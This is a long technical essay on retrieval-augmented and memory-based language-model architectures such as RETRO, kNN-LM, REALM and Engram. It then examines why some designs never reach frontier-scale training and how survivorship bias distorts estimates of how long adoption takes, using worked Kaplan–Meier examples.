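To build RETRO's database, the team cut a text collection into 64-token chunks and ran each through BERT, an older language model that turns text into vectors. Each chunk's key is the average of its vectors, and its value is the chunk's text plus the next 64 tokens of the same document. The database held 600 billion tokens during training and about 1.75 trillion, or about 28 billion keys, during evaluation.

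RETRO processes a text of 2,048 tokens in five steps:

1. Split the text into 32 chunks of 64 tokens.
2. Compute a vector for each chunk with the same BERT model.
3. Find the keys closest to that vector. Training used two neighbours per chunk. The search is approximate, but it covers two trillion tokens in about 10 milliseconds.
4. Encode the neighbours. A two-layer transformer reads all 128 tokens of each neighbour. It also attends to the chunk that led to the neighbour, so it can bring out the relevant parts.
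5. Attend to the result. In every third layer from the sixth on, the tokens of the next chunk send queries to the encoded neighbours, which supply the keys and values.

A chunk cannot use its own neighbours, because the model would need the chunk's text to search for them. The first chunk therefore gets no retrieved text. During training, the team also discarded neighbours from the same document, since their continuations could be the text the model had to predict.

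RETRO keeps BERT's parameters fixed, so the team could find the neighbours of all the training text once, before training. Searching during training would have been too slow.

One published RETRO sample starts with a prompt about beavers that live near rivers and build things. With retrieval on, the model found two passages about beaver dams and stayed on the subject. Without retrieval, it moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos.

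RETRO's additions enlarge a transformer from 7.0 billion parameters to only 7.5 billion. The team could also convert an already trained transformer by freezing its parameters and training only the new ones. This took 3 percent of the original training sequences and came close to the quality of a RETRO model trained from scratch.

### The claim about models 25 times larger

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO models with 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters, each alongside an ordinary transformer. RETRO had lower loss than the transformer at every size, and the gain did not shrink as the models grew. On some data, the gain was about as large as that from a tenfold increase in parameters.

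The best-known claim about RETRO is that it performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, with 25 times fewer parameters. RETRO is mainly compared with Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), because both beat GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. The largest RETRO model beat them on most parts, but on mathematics problems and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, it did no better than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter transformer.

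The factor of 25 leaves out the database. The index for the full collection takes 93 terabytes, more than 250 times the 350 gigabytes that GPT-3's parameters would take at two bytes each. Using more storage to reduce the number of parameters can still be worthwhile, because the model computes with only a few passages at a time.

Copying is a more serious problem for the claim. RETRO's perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, depended heavily on its retrieval database.

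| Model | Database | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 22.96 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia, 4 billion tokens | 18.97 |
| RETRO | A tenth of the full collection, 179 billion tokens | 14.95 |
| RETRO | Full collection, 1.8 trillion tokens | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 is too low to come from better prediction alone. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to test articles that were also in the database because their filter missed them.

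The RETRO team measured how much the test text overlapped with the training data. For each test chunk, they found the longest run of tokens it shared with any of its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, then recomputed the loss using only chunks whose overlap was below a given limit. RETRO benefited from overlap more than the ordinary transformer did, but it still had the lower loss on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the training data. It also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the team collected the database. The team concluded that only a modest part of the gain came from leaked test text.

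Norlund and colleagues disagreed in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), finding that most of the gain came from tokens shared by the test text and the database, and that even a small overlap could lower the loss considerably. A run of eight tokens can contain a person's full name or a date, which are the hardest tokens for a small model to predict.

Copying is useful when a user asks about something the database contains, but the overlap weakens the idea that a RETRO model of 7.5 billion parameters had the general abilities of a model 25 times its size. So do the results on question answering. After fine-tuning, RETRO answered 45.5 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 30.4 percent for the ordinary transformer without retrieval. A smaller specialised system that also read retrieved passages reached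 51.4 percent. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO did not rely enough on the passages it retrieved.

### NVIDIA's replications

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), NVIDIA researchers examined whether retrieval needs to be part of pretraining by comparing RETRO with an ordinary GPT model that received the retrieved text in its prompt. Their version of RETRO, called RETRO++, puts the best passage in the prompt and sends the others through the encoder. Neither model had trained on Natural Questions.

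| | GPT with passages in the prompt | RETRO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| After instruction tuning | 29.8% | 31.2% |

Building retrieval into the network added about 1.5 points, while instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, added more than 5 points for either model.

Later in 2023, NVIDIA built the largest RETRO model for *InstructRetro* by adding retrieval layers to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters and continuing pretraining on 100 billion tokens. The resulting model had 48 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised a new problem because most of the example requests came without suitable neighbours, and passages from the pretraining database were often irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained the model to work both with and without retrieval.

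The tuned model answered questions better than the ordinary GPT. It did about as well when the researchers removed the retrieval encoder and used the rest as a normal language model, with passages in the prompt. Pretraining with retrieval had apparently improved the model, but the model no longer needed the retrieval layers.

Neither version was trained at frontier scale. Borgeaud and colleagues trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, so their largest model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of GPT-3's compute. NVIDIA trained its model on about 1.2 trillion tokens, which puts its compute at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same level as GPT-3 three years earlier.

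### kNN-LM and REALM

kNN-LM, by Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), leaves the network unchanged and corrects its predictions, as they explain in *Generalization through Memorization*. The database holds one vector for every token of a text collection, together with the token that came next. To predict a token, the system finds stored vectors close to the network's current one and turns their next tokens into probabilities, which it mixes with the network's own: p = λ·p(neighbours) + (1 − λ)·p(network). Suppose λ = 0.12 and the network gives a rare surname a probability of 0.02, while the neighbours give it 0.8. The mixture gives it 0.11, which cuts the loss from 5.6 bits to 3.1. On WikiText103 the method lowered perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79 without any further training. Later work made the gain look less like a benefit of retrieval. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*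 (2023) recovers 55 percent of it without any search, by combining two internal vectors of the same network. Storage is another limit. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia, against 215 gigabytes for RETRO, and the network cannot reason about text that enters only as a correction to its output.

Google's *REALM* (2020) instead trains the search along with the model. The system hides some words of a sentence, retrieves documents that might help, adds them to the input and predicts the hidden words. Training rewards the retriever for documents that improved the prediction. The survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) explains that every change to the retriever makes the stored document vectors outdated, so developers have to keep recomputing them. Training can also stall if early searches return useless documents, because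 the model learns to ignore them and the retriever then gets no signal to improve. Another survey, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), cites later experiments showing that REALM was undertrained. Recomputing the vectors had also kept REALM's database small, and Borgeaud and colleagues avoided this step by freezing BERT. Adding retrieved text to the input stayed in use longer than REALM's training method.

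### Retrieval through the prompt

Today's assistants usually get outside text through a search tool. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs the search, and the results go into the prompt. The network needs no special layers, since full or sparse attention processes the results like any other tokens. NVIDIA's description of DeepSeek-V4 lists retrieved text, along with tool outputs, code and logs, as part of an AI agent's context.

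RETRO could read more outside text than a prompt could hold in 2021. For a 2,048-token input, the length of GPT-3's whole context, it read about 8,000 tokens of outside text, with two neighbours of 128 tokens for each chunk of the input. A model with a million-token context can fit more than a hundred times that much text in its prompt.

Keeping search results in the context also takes much less memory than it used to. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from September 2026, puts the main memory needed at 890 bytes per token, or about 9 megabytes for 10,000 tokens of search results. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that a million tokens needed more than 130 terabytes before 2022, although much of that was the table of attention scores, which FlashAttention removed.

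Franzen (2026), reporting on the launch for VentureBeat, gives the model's off-peak prices as 15 cents per million tokens of new input and 0.3 cents per million tokens of saved input. At those rates, 10,000 tokens of search results cost 0.15 cents to read the first time and 0.003 cents each time the model reuses them.

Before training RETRO, its developer has to compute a vector for every chunk of the database and find neighbours for the whole training text. Changing the chunk length or the embedding model means repeating both steps and probably retraining the network, which has learned to use one particular kind of retrieval result.

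Borgeaud and colleagues pointed out that updating RETRO's database takes far less compute than retraining an ordinary model. A model with a search tool has the same advantage and is more flexible. The developer can quickly switch it from an encyclopedia to a company's files or the live web, and the model can search again if the first results are poor. RETRO always searches for text that resembles the last 64 tokens, whether or not the model needs more information.

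For some uses RETRO's approach still takes less computation, because the work done by its cross-attention grows only in proportion to the amount of retrieved text. Researchers are still studying how far retrieval can replace pretraining. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes REALM, RETRO and the later system Atlas as evidence that a model can move knowledge out of its parameters into external memory. But no public description of a frontier model mentions a layer that searches a text database, though developers of closed models publish too little to rule it out.

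### Engram: a learned table instead of a text database

In January 2026, DeepSeek and Peking University revived the idea of memory that needs little computation, in a different form. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that networks use computation to recognise fixed phrases. In an example from earlier research, a language model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents a country at the last word, and takes about six layers to represent the right person. A table could provide that representation directly.

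Their module, Engram, is such a table. The version in the ACL 2026 proceedings calls it Deep Sparse Embedding. At each token it works as follows:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short phrases, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Apply eight hash functions to each phrase. Each function turns the phrase into a row number in its own table.
3. Read those rows, which are learned vectors, and join them into one long vector e.
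4. Compute a gate α between 0 and 1 by comparing e with the network's current vector h: α = σ(h·W_K e/√d), after rescaling both h and W_K e to a standard size. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Add α·W_V e, passed through a small convolution, to the network's vector.

The eight hash functions limit the effect of collisions, because two phrases may map to the same row in one table but almost never in all eight. The gate suppresses rows that do not fit the context.

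Engram learns the vectors in its table along with its other parameters, so it stores no text and needs no search. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the GPU needs them.

| | RETRO | Text in the prompt | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network receives | Encoded passages | Ordinary tokens | Learned vectors |
| How it finds them | Similar meaning | Any search tool | The exact last few tokens |
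| When | Every 64 tokens | When the model or the software asks | Every token |
| How to change the content | Replace the database | Replace the source | Train again |

Engram is therefore mainly an alternative to memorising facts in a model's parameters. Unlike a search tool, it cannot look up today's news.

### How much memory, and what it gains

Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameters of a mixture of experts fixed and varied how they split the idle ones between the experts and the table. The loss was lowest when the table had 20 to 25 percent of them. In models of 9.9 billion parameters, that split lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. A model with 60 percent in the table was about as good as one with no table, and larger shares made it worse, because a table cannot do computation that depends on context.

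The researchers then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each, with 3.8 billion active parameters in every case.

| | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters in the table | – | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
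| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The comparison is fair because the first two models have the same size and compute. The abstract reports an MMLU gain of 3.4 points, which matches the result on a corrected version of the test. On the original test, the gain is 3.0. Reasoning improved more than knowledge, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to depth, since a network that gets phrases from a table has more layers left for other work. But training each model took only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the method's developers ran the tests themselves.

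### Engram in released models

DeepSeek released a model with Engram, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, eight months after the paper. It has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables. The tables make up about 27 percent of its idle parameters, close to the recommended share. The model also looks up phrases of four tokens and leaves out the small convolution. The technical report calls the Engram parameters "newly introduced", so the earlier DeepSeek-V4 apparently did not have them.

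Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the released tables in *Let the Gate Decide*. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and 0.20 to 0.26 on the three tokens of the unusual title. The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. After the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist. When they set the tables to zero, its PopQA score fell 36.8 points from 52.4.

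That drop overstates what the tables add, because a network trained with a table relies on it for facts it might otherwise have stored elsewhere, and loses those facts when the table is removed. In the fair comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the model with Engram scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA than the model without it. The effect may be larger in a bigger model, but testing that would require training a second V4.1-Flash without the tables.

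The main drawback is memory use. Chen and colleagues found that the tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40 percent of the released file. On a machine with eight GPUs, moving them from GPU memory to ordinary memory leaves nine times as much room for the saved context of users' requests.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table in one of its first layers, according to Chen and colleagues, so the idea has spread beyond its inventors. But DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens with 16 billion active parameters, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the frontier threshold of about 5 × 10²⁵.

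A larger model might cross the threshold. DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family and promised a V4.1-Pro. In early November, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, claimed that V4.1-Pro was in limited testing. Its main evidence was a blogger's test in which the model called V4-Pro scored higher than before. But DeepSeek had announced that it would route all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from mid-September, which could explain the score just as well. If V4.1-Pro includes Engram and has as many active parameters as V4-Pro, 49 billion, its pretraining would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

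## Why designs stop before the largest training runs

A design may be missing from the largest training runs because it works badly at scale, runs slowly on today's chips, is risky to switch to, has a simpler substitute, or has never been tried at that size. We would expect different evidence under each explanation, so we can use the record to partly tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
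|---|---|---|
| The design is worse at scale | Its loss improves more slowly than the baseline's as operations increase | It matches the baseline per operation at every size |
| Hardware and software favour its rivals | Good loss per operation but poor loss per GPU-hour, then a revival once fast code exists | Fast code exists and developers still ignore it |
| Switching is too costly or risky | Good results in medium-sized models, then no large run | It is cheap to add to a trained model, yet does not spread |
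| Something simpler does the job | Interest fades when the simpler method arrives and returns if the job outgrows it | The job remains undone |
| Nobody ran the large test | No published result beyond a certain size | A large run with a matched baseline |

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

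Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses deep learning as its main example. Most of the ingredients existed by 1989, but CPUs move data through one narrow channel, which was too slow for the matrix multiplications in a deep network. Deep networks took off only after researchers started using GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

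Hooker expects unusual designs to fall further behind with each generation of chips as hardware becomes more specialised. She estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and the chip pays off only if demand lasts more than three years. Chipmakers therefore build for operations that are already popular, above all matrix multiplication.

The argument is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, there are few data points. Nobody can rerun history to see whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Hardware also adapts to research. Hooker notes that chipmakers had started to support sparse networks, in which many parameters are zero, once there was wide agreement that sparsity was useful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly to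 create a market for it. That advice is reasonable for a popular idea but does little for one that only a few laboratories believe in.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer, warning that chips optimised for it may crowd out text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually removing noise instead of writing one token after another. Slow hardware may not be the main obstacle, however, because Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a speed of 1,479 tokens per second for Google's Gemini Diffusion.

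### What happened when researchers compiled capsule code

Hooker's most recent example of a possible loser is the capsule network. It comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who ran into the problem while researching capsules.

Programs for training neural networks rely on kernels, which are routines written for a particular chip. (They are unrelated to the kernel methods behind linear attention.) Engineers put great effort into a small set of kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution. A researcher whose design needs a different operation has to write a new kernel, ask a compiler to generate one, or assemble the operation from existing kernels.

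According to Colyer's (2019) summary, Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but caused trouble on GPUs and Google's TPU chips. Compilers often produced slow code. After an hour of automatic search, one compiled kernel for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. Another compiler, Tensor Comprehensions, took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-written GPU code, but that was only one kernel in a potentially large program.

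The best practical option was to build the capsule operations from ones the standard software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Fast kernels also require their data in a fixed order, so a program that combines several of them spends additional time reordering data between steps.

The measurements partly support the hardware explanation. Unusual operations ran far below the chips' top speed, which must have discouraged some researchers. When Facebook released Tensor Comprehensions in 2018, it described the engineering needed to go beyond standard kernels as intimidating and hoped to cut it from days or weeks to minutes. But slow code is not evidence that capsules would have worked at scale if they had run faster.

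### Why faster code did not rescue capsules

If slow kernels were the main obstacle for capsule networks, faster ones should have revived the design, and some appeared early. Nair and Jiang's *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018) made training 2.2 times faster within months of the compiler's release. *CapsAcc* (2018) proposed a chip built for capsules, after GPU measurements showed that the final capsule layer was about ten times slower than the layers before it.

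Engineers disagreed about why capsule networks ran slowly. *CapsAcc* attributes the slowness to the squashing function and concludes that computation was the bottleneck, while a later group blamed constant traffic to off-chip memory. That group's design moved routing into the memory itself and ran 2.44 times faster than a GPU alone, according to *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021).

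Faster routing could also bring only a limited speedup. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) reports that routing took 74.6 percent of the running time on average across 12 small capsule networks. If routing took no time, those networks would run 3.9 times faster (1/0.254). Training compute for leading language models currently grows about fivefold a year, so developers gain a factor of 3.9 in roughly ten months.

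This limit may be too low for larger networks. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) notes that the prediction vectors are also slow to compute, so faster routing alone would not solve the problem. It still treats the mismatch with current hardware and software as a central obstacle, and says that capsules that ran well and kept their advantages would be a significant breakthrough.

Seven months later, Mitterreiter and colleagues argued that it was "most likely not possible to scale CapsNets beyond toy examples". Their capsule networks became less accurate as they got deeper, on images so small that slow code was at most a nuisance. The 2017 design also needs a number of parameters for large images that no kernel can reduce. For capsules in their published form, the evidence therefore favours the first explanation, that the design is worse at scale.

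The capsule variants that improved results moved towards attention, which already ran fast. Faster code might still have let researchers try more variants, and one of these might have fixed the dead capsules.

### Linear attention improved along with its code

Linear attention seems to be a better example of the hardware lottery. Its early versions needed custom GPU code to train quickly. By 2026 developers had fast kernels for it, and Moonshot used it in most layers of Kimi K3.

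But K3's design differs from the one developers passed over. Kimi Delta Attention can overwrite and forget, and a quarter of K3's layers use full attention. Contexts had also become far longer. Any of these changes could have brought linear attention back without better kernels.

In the comparison published with Hyena, the 2020 form of linear attention had much higher perplexity (it predicted text much worse) than full attention in a network of the same size. Faster code would not have closed that gap, because perplexity does not depend on how fast the code runs. Linear attention probably needed better code to return, but better code alone was not enough.

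The two causes may also be connected, because researchers with fast code can run more experiments and so find improvements such as the delta rule sooner. If so, slow early kernels delay both a design's training runs and the search for a better version. Measuring the effect would require training the 2020 design with 2026 kernels on long contexts and comparing it with both full attention and the newer version.

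Hyena fits the hardware explanation more clearly. It matched a transformer's loss with fewer operations but would probably have needed more GPU time to train on short texts. This penalty mattered less on long DNA sequences, and a very large DNA model did use Hyena layers.

### The price of a failed run

Even a design that works and runs fast at small scale may be a poor choice for a company that can train only a few very large models. Suppose a new design needs a fraction *s* less compute than the known one and has a probability *p* of working at large scale. If it fails, the company has to train the known design too. Counting the known design's compute as 1, the new run uses 1 − *s*, and the company needs another 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Trying the new design first saves compute on average only if *p* is greater than 1 − *s*.

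| Compute saved by the new design | Chance of success needed if failure shows only at the end | Chance needed if failure shows after a fifth of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Hyena in its main language test) | 82% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 25% | 6% |

A company therefore needs to be very confident before it adopts a design with a modest saving, unless it can spot failure early. That may be difficult, since MiniMax noticed its hybrid's weakness only at larger scale. The calculation leaves out the delay and the work of rewriting software, which make switching less attractive, and the savings in later models, which make it more attractive.

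Large training runs of the known design can also disappoint. Dubach writes that OpenAI spent at least $500 million per major run on its Orion model, which matched GPT-4 after 20 percent of its training and improved little after that. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. He gives no source for these figures, so they are at best a rough indication of what a disappointing run costs.

Companies can reduce the risk of adopting a new design by converting a trained model. When DeepSeek switched V3 to sparse attention, it kept a working full-attention model to fall back on. RETRO's developers could also add their design to a trained transformer with little extra training, but it still did not spread, so the difficulty of switching cannot be the main reason.

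### How Google's researchers describe their choices

Developers seldom publicly explain why they rejected an architecture, but some Google researchers have described how they choose. According to notes published by gdymind, Jeff Dean, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said that Gemini 3 was "of course" still a transformer, and that its progress came from many small ideas, each worth perhaps 3, 5 or 8 percent, tested in small experiments. If three such gains combined without interfering, they would give a total of about 17 percent, close to what Hyena offered, and the team could drop any idea that failed without losing the others.

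Dean and three other Gemini leaders gave a similar account in a 2026 conversation, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. They said that many people run small experiments and present the results, and the team combines the promising ones. One of the four had expected more progress by now towards "less structured model architectures". The reply was that these could still be interesting, but "what we are doing seems to be working quite well".

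Sebastian Borgeaud, first author on the RETRO paper, now leads pretraining for Gemini 3. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, he says "we have a certain budget of complexity we can use" and describes a similar limit on research risk. His team often prefers a slightly worse version of an idea if it is simpler, because complexity makes later progress harder. He was not talking about RETRO, but a design like RETRO, which needs a text database, a search index and extra layers, would use much of such a budget.

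These statements fit the switching-cost explanation best. Hardware still matters, but Dean says he spends much of his time thinking about future chips for running models, so Google can at least adapt its hardware to its own plans. The evidence is limited to informal remarks from one company, whose leaders were guarded about details. Somebody interrupted with "Don't tell!" when the conversation turned to how Google trains small models from large ones.

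Small experiments are much less reliable for predicting how replacement architectures will perform at scale than for predicting the effect of refinements. A company that depends on them will keep finding gains of a few percent, but it may never do a large training run with a design whose advantage appears only at scale.

### When something simpler does the job

RETRO fits the fourth explanation well, since NVIDIA found that putting retrieved passages in the prompt gave most of the benefit. Similarly, attention removed much of the need for neural Turing machines.

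If this explanation is right, a design should return when the job becomes too big for the simpler method. FlashAttention was enough for short contexts, but companies went back to sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between tokens, when contexts reached hundreds of thousands of tokens. Rewritable memory like that in Titans could likewise return if models have to work for so long that storing every token becomes impractical.

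The explanation is also easy to misuse, since almost any design that disappeared had some competitor. It is convincing only when someone has compared the design with its competitor on the same task, as NVIDIA did for RETRO. There is no comparable test of a large neural Turing machine against a large transformer.

### Negative evidence and no evidence

A list of frontier models doesn't show whether a missing design failed a test or was never tested, and these two cases justify different conclusions. HybridNorm is a clear example of a failure, since it passed a strict test in a small model but then failed to train in a larger one. This is evidence against HybridNorm only at that size and with those settings.

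MiniMax's complaint about linear attention is less useful, because the company published no measurements for it. No public results exist for a large language model that uses Hyena without attention. Recurrences later replaced Hyena, which is a reason to doubt that it would have succeeded, but nobody has shown that it fails at 100 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the sparse memory networks of 2016 fail at that scale either.

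A design's absence from the largest training runs can still be weak evidence against it, because companies test designs privately and seldom publish failures. Suppose that 30 percent of designs with good small-scale results would work at scale, and that companies privately test half of them and publicly adopt every one that works. A design that nobody has adopted then has an 18 percent chance of working (0.15/0.85). If companies test only a tenth of the designs, the chance is 28 percent, close to the original 30. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the share of designs that companies test privately, which they do not publish.

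## How survivorship bias distorts estimates of the time to scale

Estimates of how long a good architecture takes to reach the largest training runs have to start from past cases. The easiest cases to collect are the designs in today's models, because developers name them in their technical reports. Developers don't list the designs they never considered, so a sample collected this way contains only successes. The error that comes from studying only successes is called survivorship bias.

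An estimate of the time to scale depends on both the chance that a design ever reaches scale and the lag if it does. A list of successes gives some information about the lag but none about the chance. For example, a list of three designs that each took two years would be the same whether there were four promising designs or four hundred.

### Unfinished, missing and closed cases

Some architectures had not reached scale when observation ended but still could, which statisticians call right-censoring. Hyena, for example, appeared in February 2023 and had not reached scale by December 2026, so if it ever does, its lag will be longer than three years and ten months. A censored case is still informative because it rules out every shorter lag.

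A list of the designs found in 2026 models also leaves out those that will reach scale later. A design published in 2025 can be on the list only if it reached scale within about a year, while a design from 2017 had nine years. This right truncation makes recent successes look fast, because the slower ones are not yet on the list.

An architecture may also never reach frontier training because of a competing outcome, meaning another event that prevents scaling or makes it unlikely. For example, putting search results in the prompt replaced most of what RETRO did, so a frontier model with RETRO's layers is unlikely. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study the time to a second heart attack and some patients die of cancer first.

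### A worked sample of ten designs

Of ten hypothetical designs, three reached scale, after 2, 3 and 6 years. The other seven had not reached scale when observation ended, after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 years.

The median lag among the designs that reached scale is 3 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, also includes the seven designs that had not reached scale, each for as long as it was observed. For each year in which a design reached scale, the method calculates the share of designs still waiting and under observation that did not reach scale that year. Multiplying these shares up to a given year gives the estimated chance that a design is still waiting after that year.

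| Year | Designs still waiting and observed | Reached scale | Share that did not | Chance of still waiting | Chance of having reached scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.900 × 8/9 = 0.800 | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.800 × 5/6 = 0.667 | 33% |

Only six designs remain in year 6, because two have reached scale and observation of two others ended after years 4 and 5. By convention, the design last observed in year 6 still counts in that year. The median lag is the year in which the last column reaches 50 percent, but the column never does, so the sample has no median.

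The 3-year median is calculated correctly, but it covers only the designs that had already succeeded. If two of the seven unfinished designs each reach scale after ten years, the successes will have lags of 2, 3, 6, 10 and 10 years, and the median will double to 6.

Simpler ways to estimate the chance are biased in different directions. Dropping the unfinished cases gives 100 percent. Counting them as failures gives 30 percent, but this assumes that a design observed for four years has no chance of scaling later. Dropping only the two designs observed for less than six years gives 3 out of 8, or 38 percent, but this excludes recent designs that have not scaled while keeping recent ones that have.

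The Kaplan–Meier figure is also very uncertain, because ten cases are too few for any statistical method to give a precise estimate. Its standard error in year 6 is about 16 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to about 65 percent.

Competing outcomes, which prevent a design from ever reaching scale, need a different calculation. If other methods had replaced the two designs that dropped out after years 4 and 5, three of the ten would have succeeded by year 6, and the estimate would be 30 percent. Kaplan–Meier gives 33 percent because it assumes that designs that drop out have the same prospects as those that remain. The gap widens when many designs drop out for good.

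| Mistake | Estimated chance of reaching scale | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only successes | Too high, 100% by construction | No error if the list includes every success, early or late |
| Leaving out unfinished cases | Too high | Too short, because the slow successes are still to come |
| Counting unfinished cases as failures | Too low | Too short, for the same reason |
| Right truncation | Too high, if recent designs become known only by succeeding | Too short, especially for recent designs |
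| Counting abandoned designs as unfinished | Too high | Slightly too long |

It is hard to know which designs to count as abandoned. An observer could reasonably have counted linear attention as abandoned in 2022, when FlashAttention seemed to have removed the need for it, but three years later MiniMax trained a very large model that mostly used linear attention.

### How truncation creates a false speed-up

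Suppose researchers publish two designs a year from 2017 on that are certain to reach scale, one after two years and one after six. The true average lag is four years for each year's designs. At the end of 2026, someone lists the designs that have reached scale.

| Published | Fast designs on the list | Slow designs on the list | Average lag on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 4 | 4 | 4 years |
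| 2021–2024 | 4 | 0 | 2 years |
| 2025–2026 | 0 | 0 | – |

The lag seems to have halved, although nothing has changed. The slow designs of 2021 will not appear until 2027.

A real list, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), has the same problem. It covers 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Barnett estimated the compute behind each original paper to see whether governments could slow progress by capping the compute available to researchers. Capping a project's compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or its hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

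Barnett's list includes only successful methods, which is reasonable for a question about methods that worked. It leaves out the compute spent on failed experiments, so he calls his compute estimates a lower bound on what researchers used. Because all 36 methods were chosen from successes, the list cannot be used to estimate how often a new method succeeds.

The list dates each innovation, so it can also be used to calculate lags, but survivorship bias distorts them as estimates of the time to scale. Eight of the 36 innovations are changes to the architecture. The last column below gives the time from each innovation's date to the report on the first of the two models in which Barnett records it.

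| Architecture change | Date | Age when the model appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.1 years |
| Simpler rescaling of vectors (RMSNorm) | October 2019 | 4.8 years |
| Gated feed-forward step (SwiGLU) | February 2020 | 4.4 years |
| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | 3.5 years |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | 1.2 years |
| Adjusted rotary embedding for long texts | September 2023 | 0.8 years |
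| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | January 2024 | 1.0 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | 0.6 years |

The median age is 2.3 years. Adoption seems to have sped up enormously since 2023 because designs from that year that take longer to adopt are not on the list yet. DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024, when a design published in May 2023 could be at most 19 months old. The ages also differ from the true lags, because earlier models had already used several of these changes and DeepSeek-V3 itself fell below the threshold for a frontier run.

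Some entries have a lag of zero because the method was published in the same paper as the model that used it. Meta did this with its scaling laws for Llama 3, and DeepSeek did it with its version of multi-token prediction, a training method in which the model predicts several tokens ahead. A company that publishes a method only after using it seems to have adopted it instantly. Barnett also notes that developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3. In-house designs therefore probably shorten the apparent lag further.

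A list taken from two recent models also misses designs that succeeded but later fell out of use. GPT-3's sparse attention, for example, is not among the 36 because neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 used it. Designs that stay in use for a long time are more likely to appear on such a list, but they can be dropped too. Both models use rotary position embedding, but Kimi K3 has no position embedding, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

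### Lists made before the results were in

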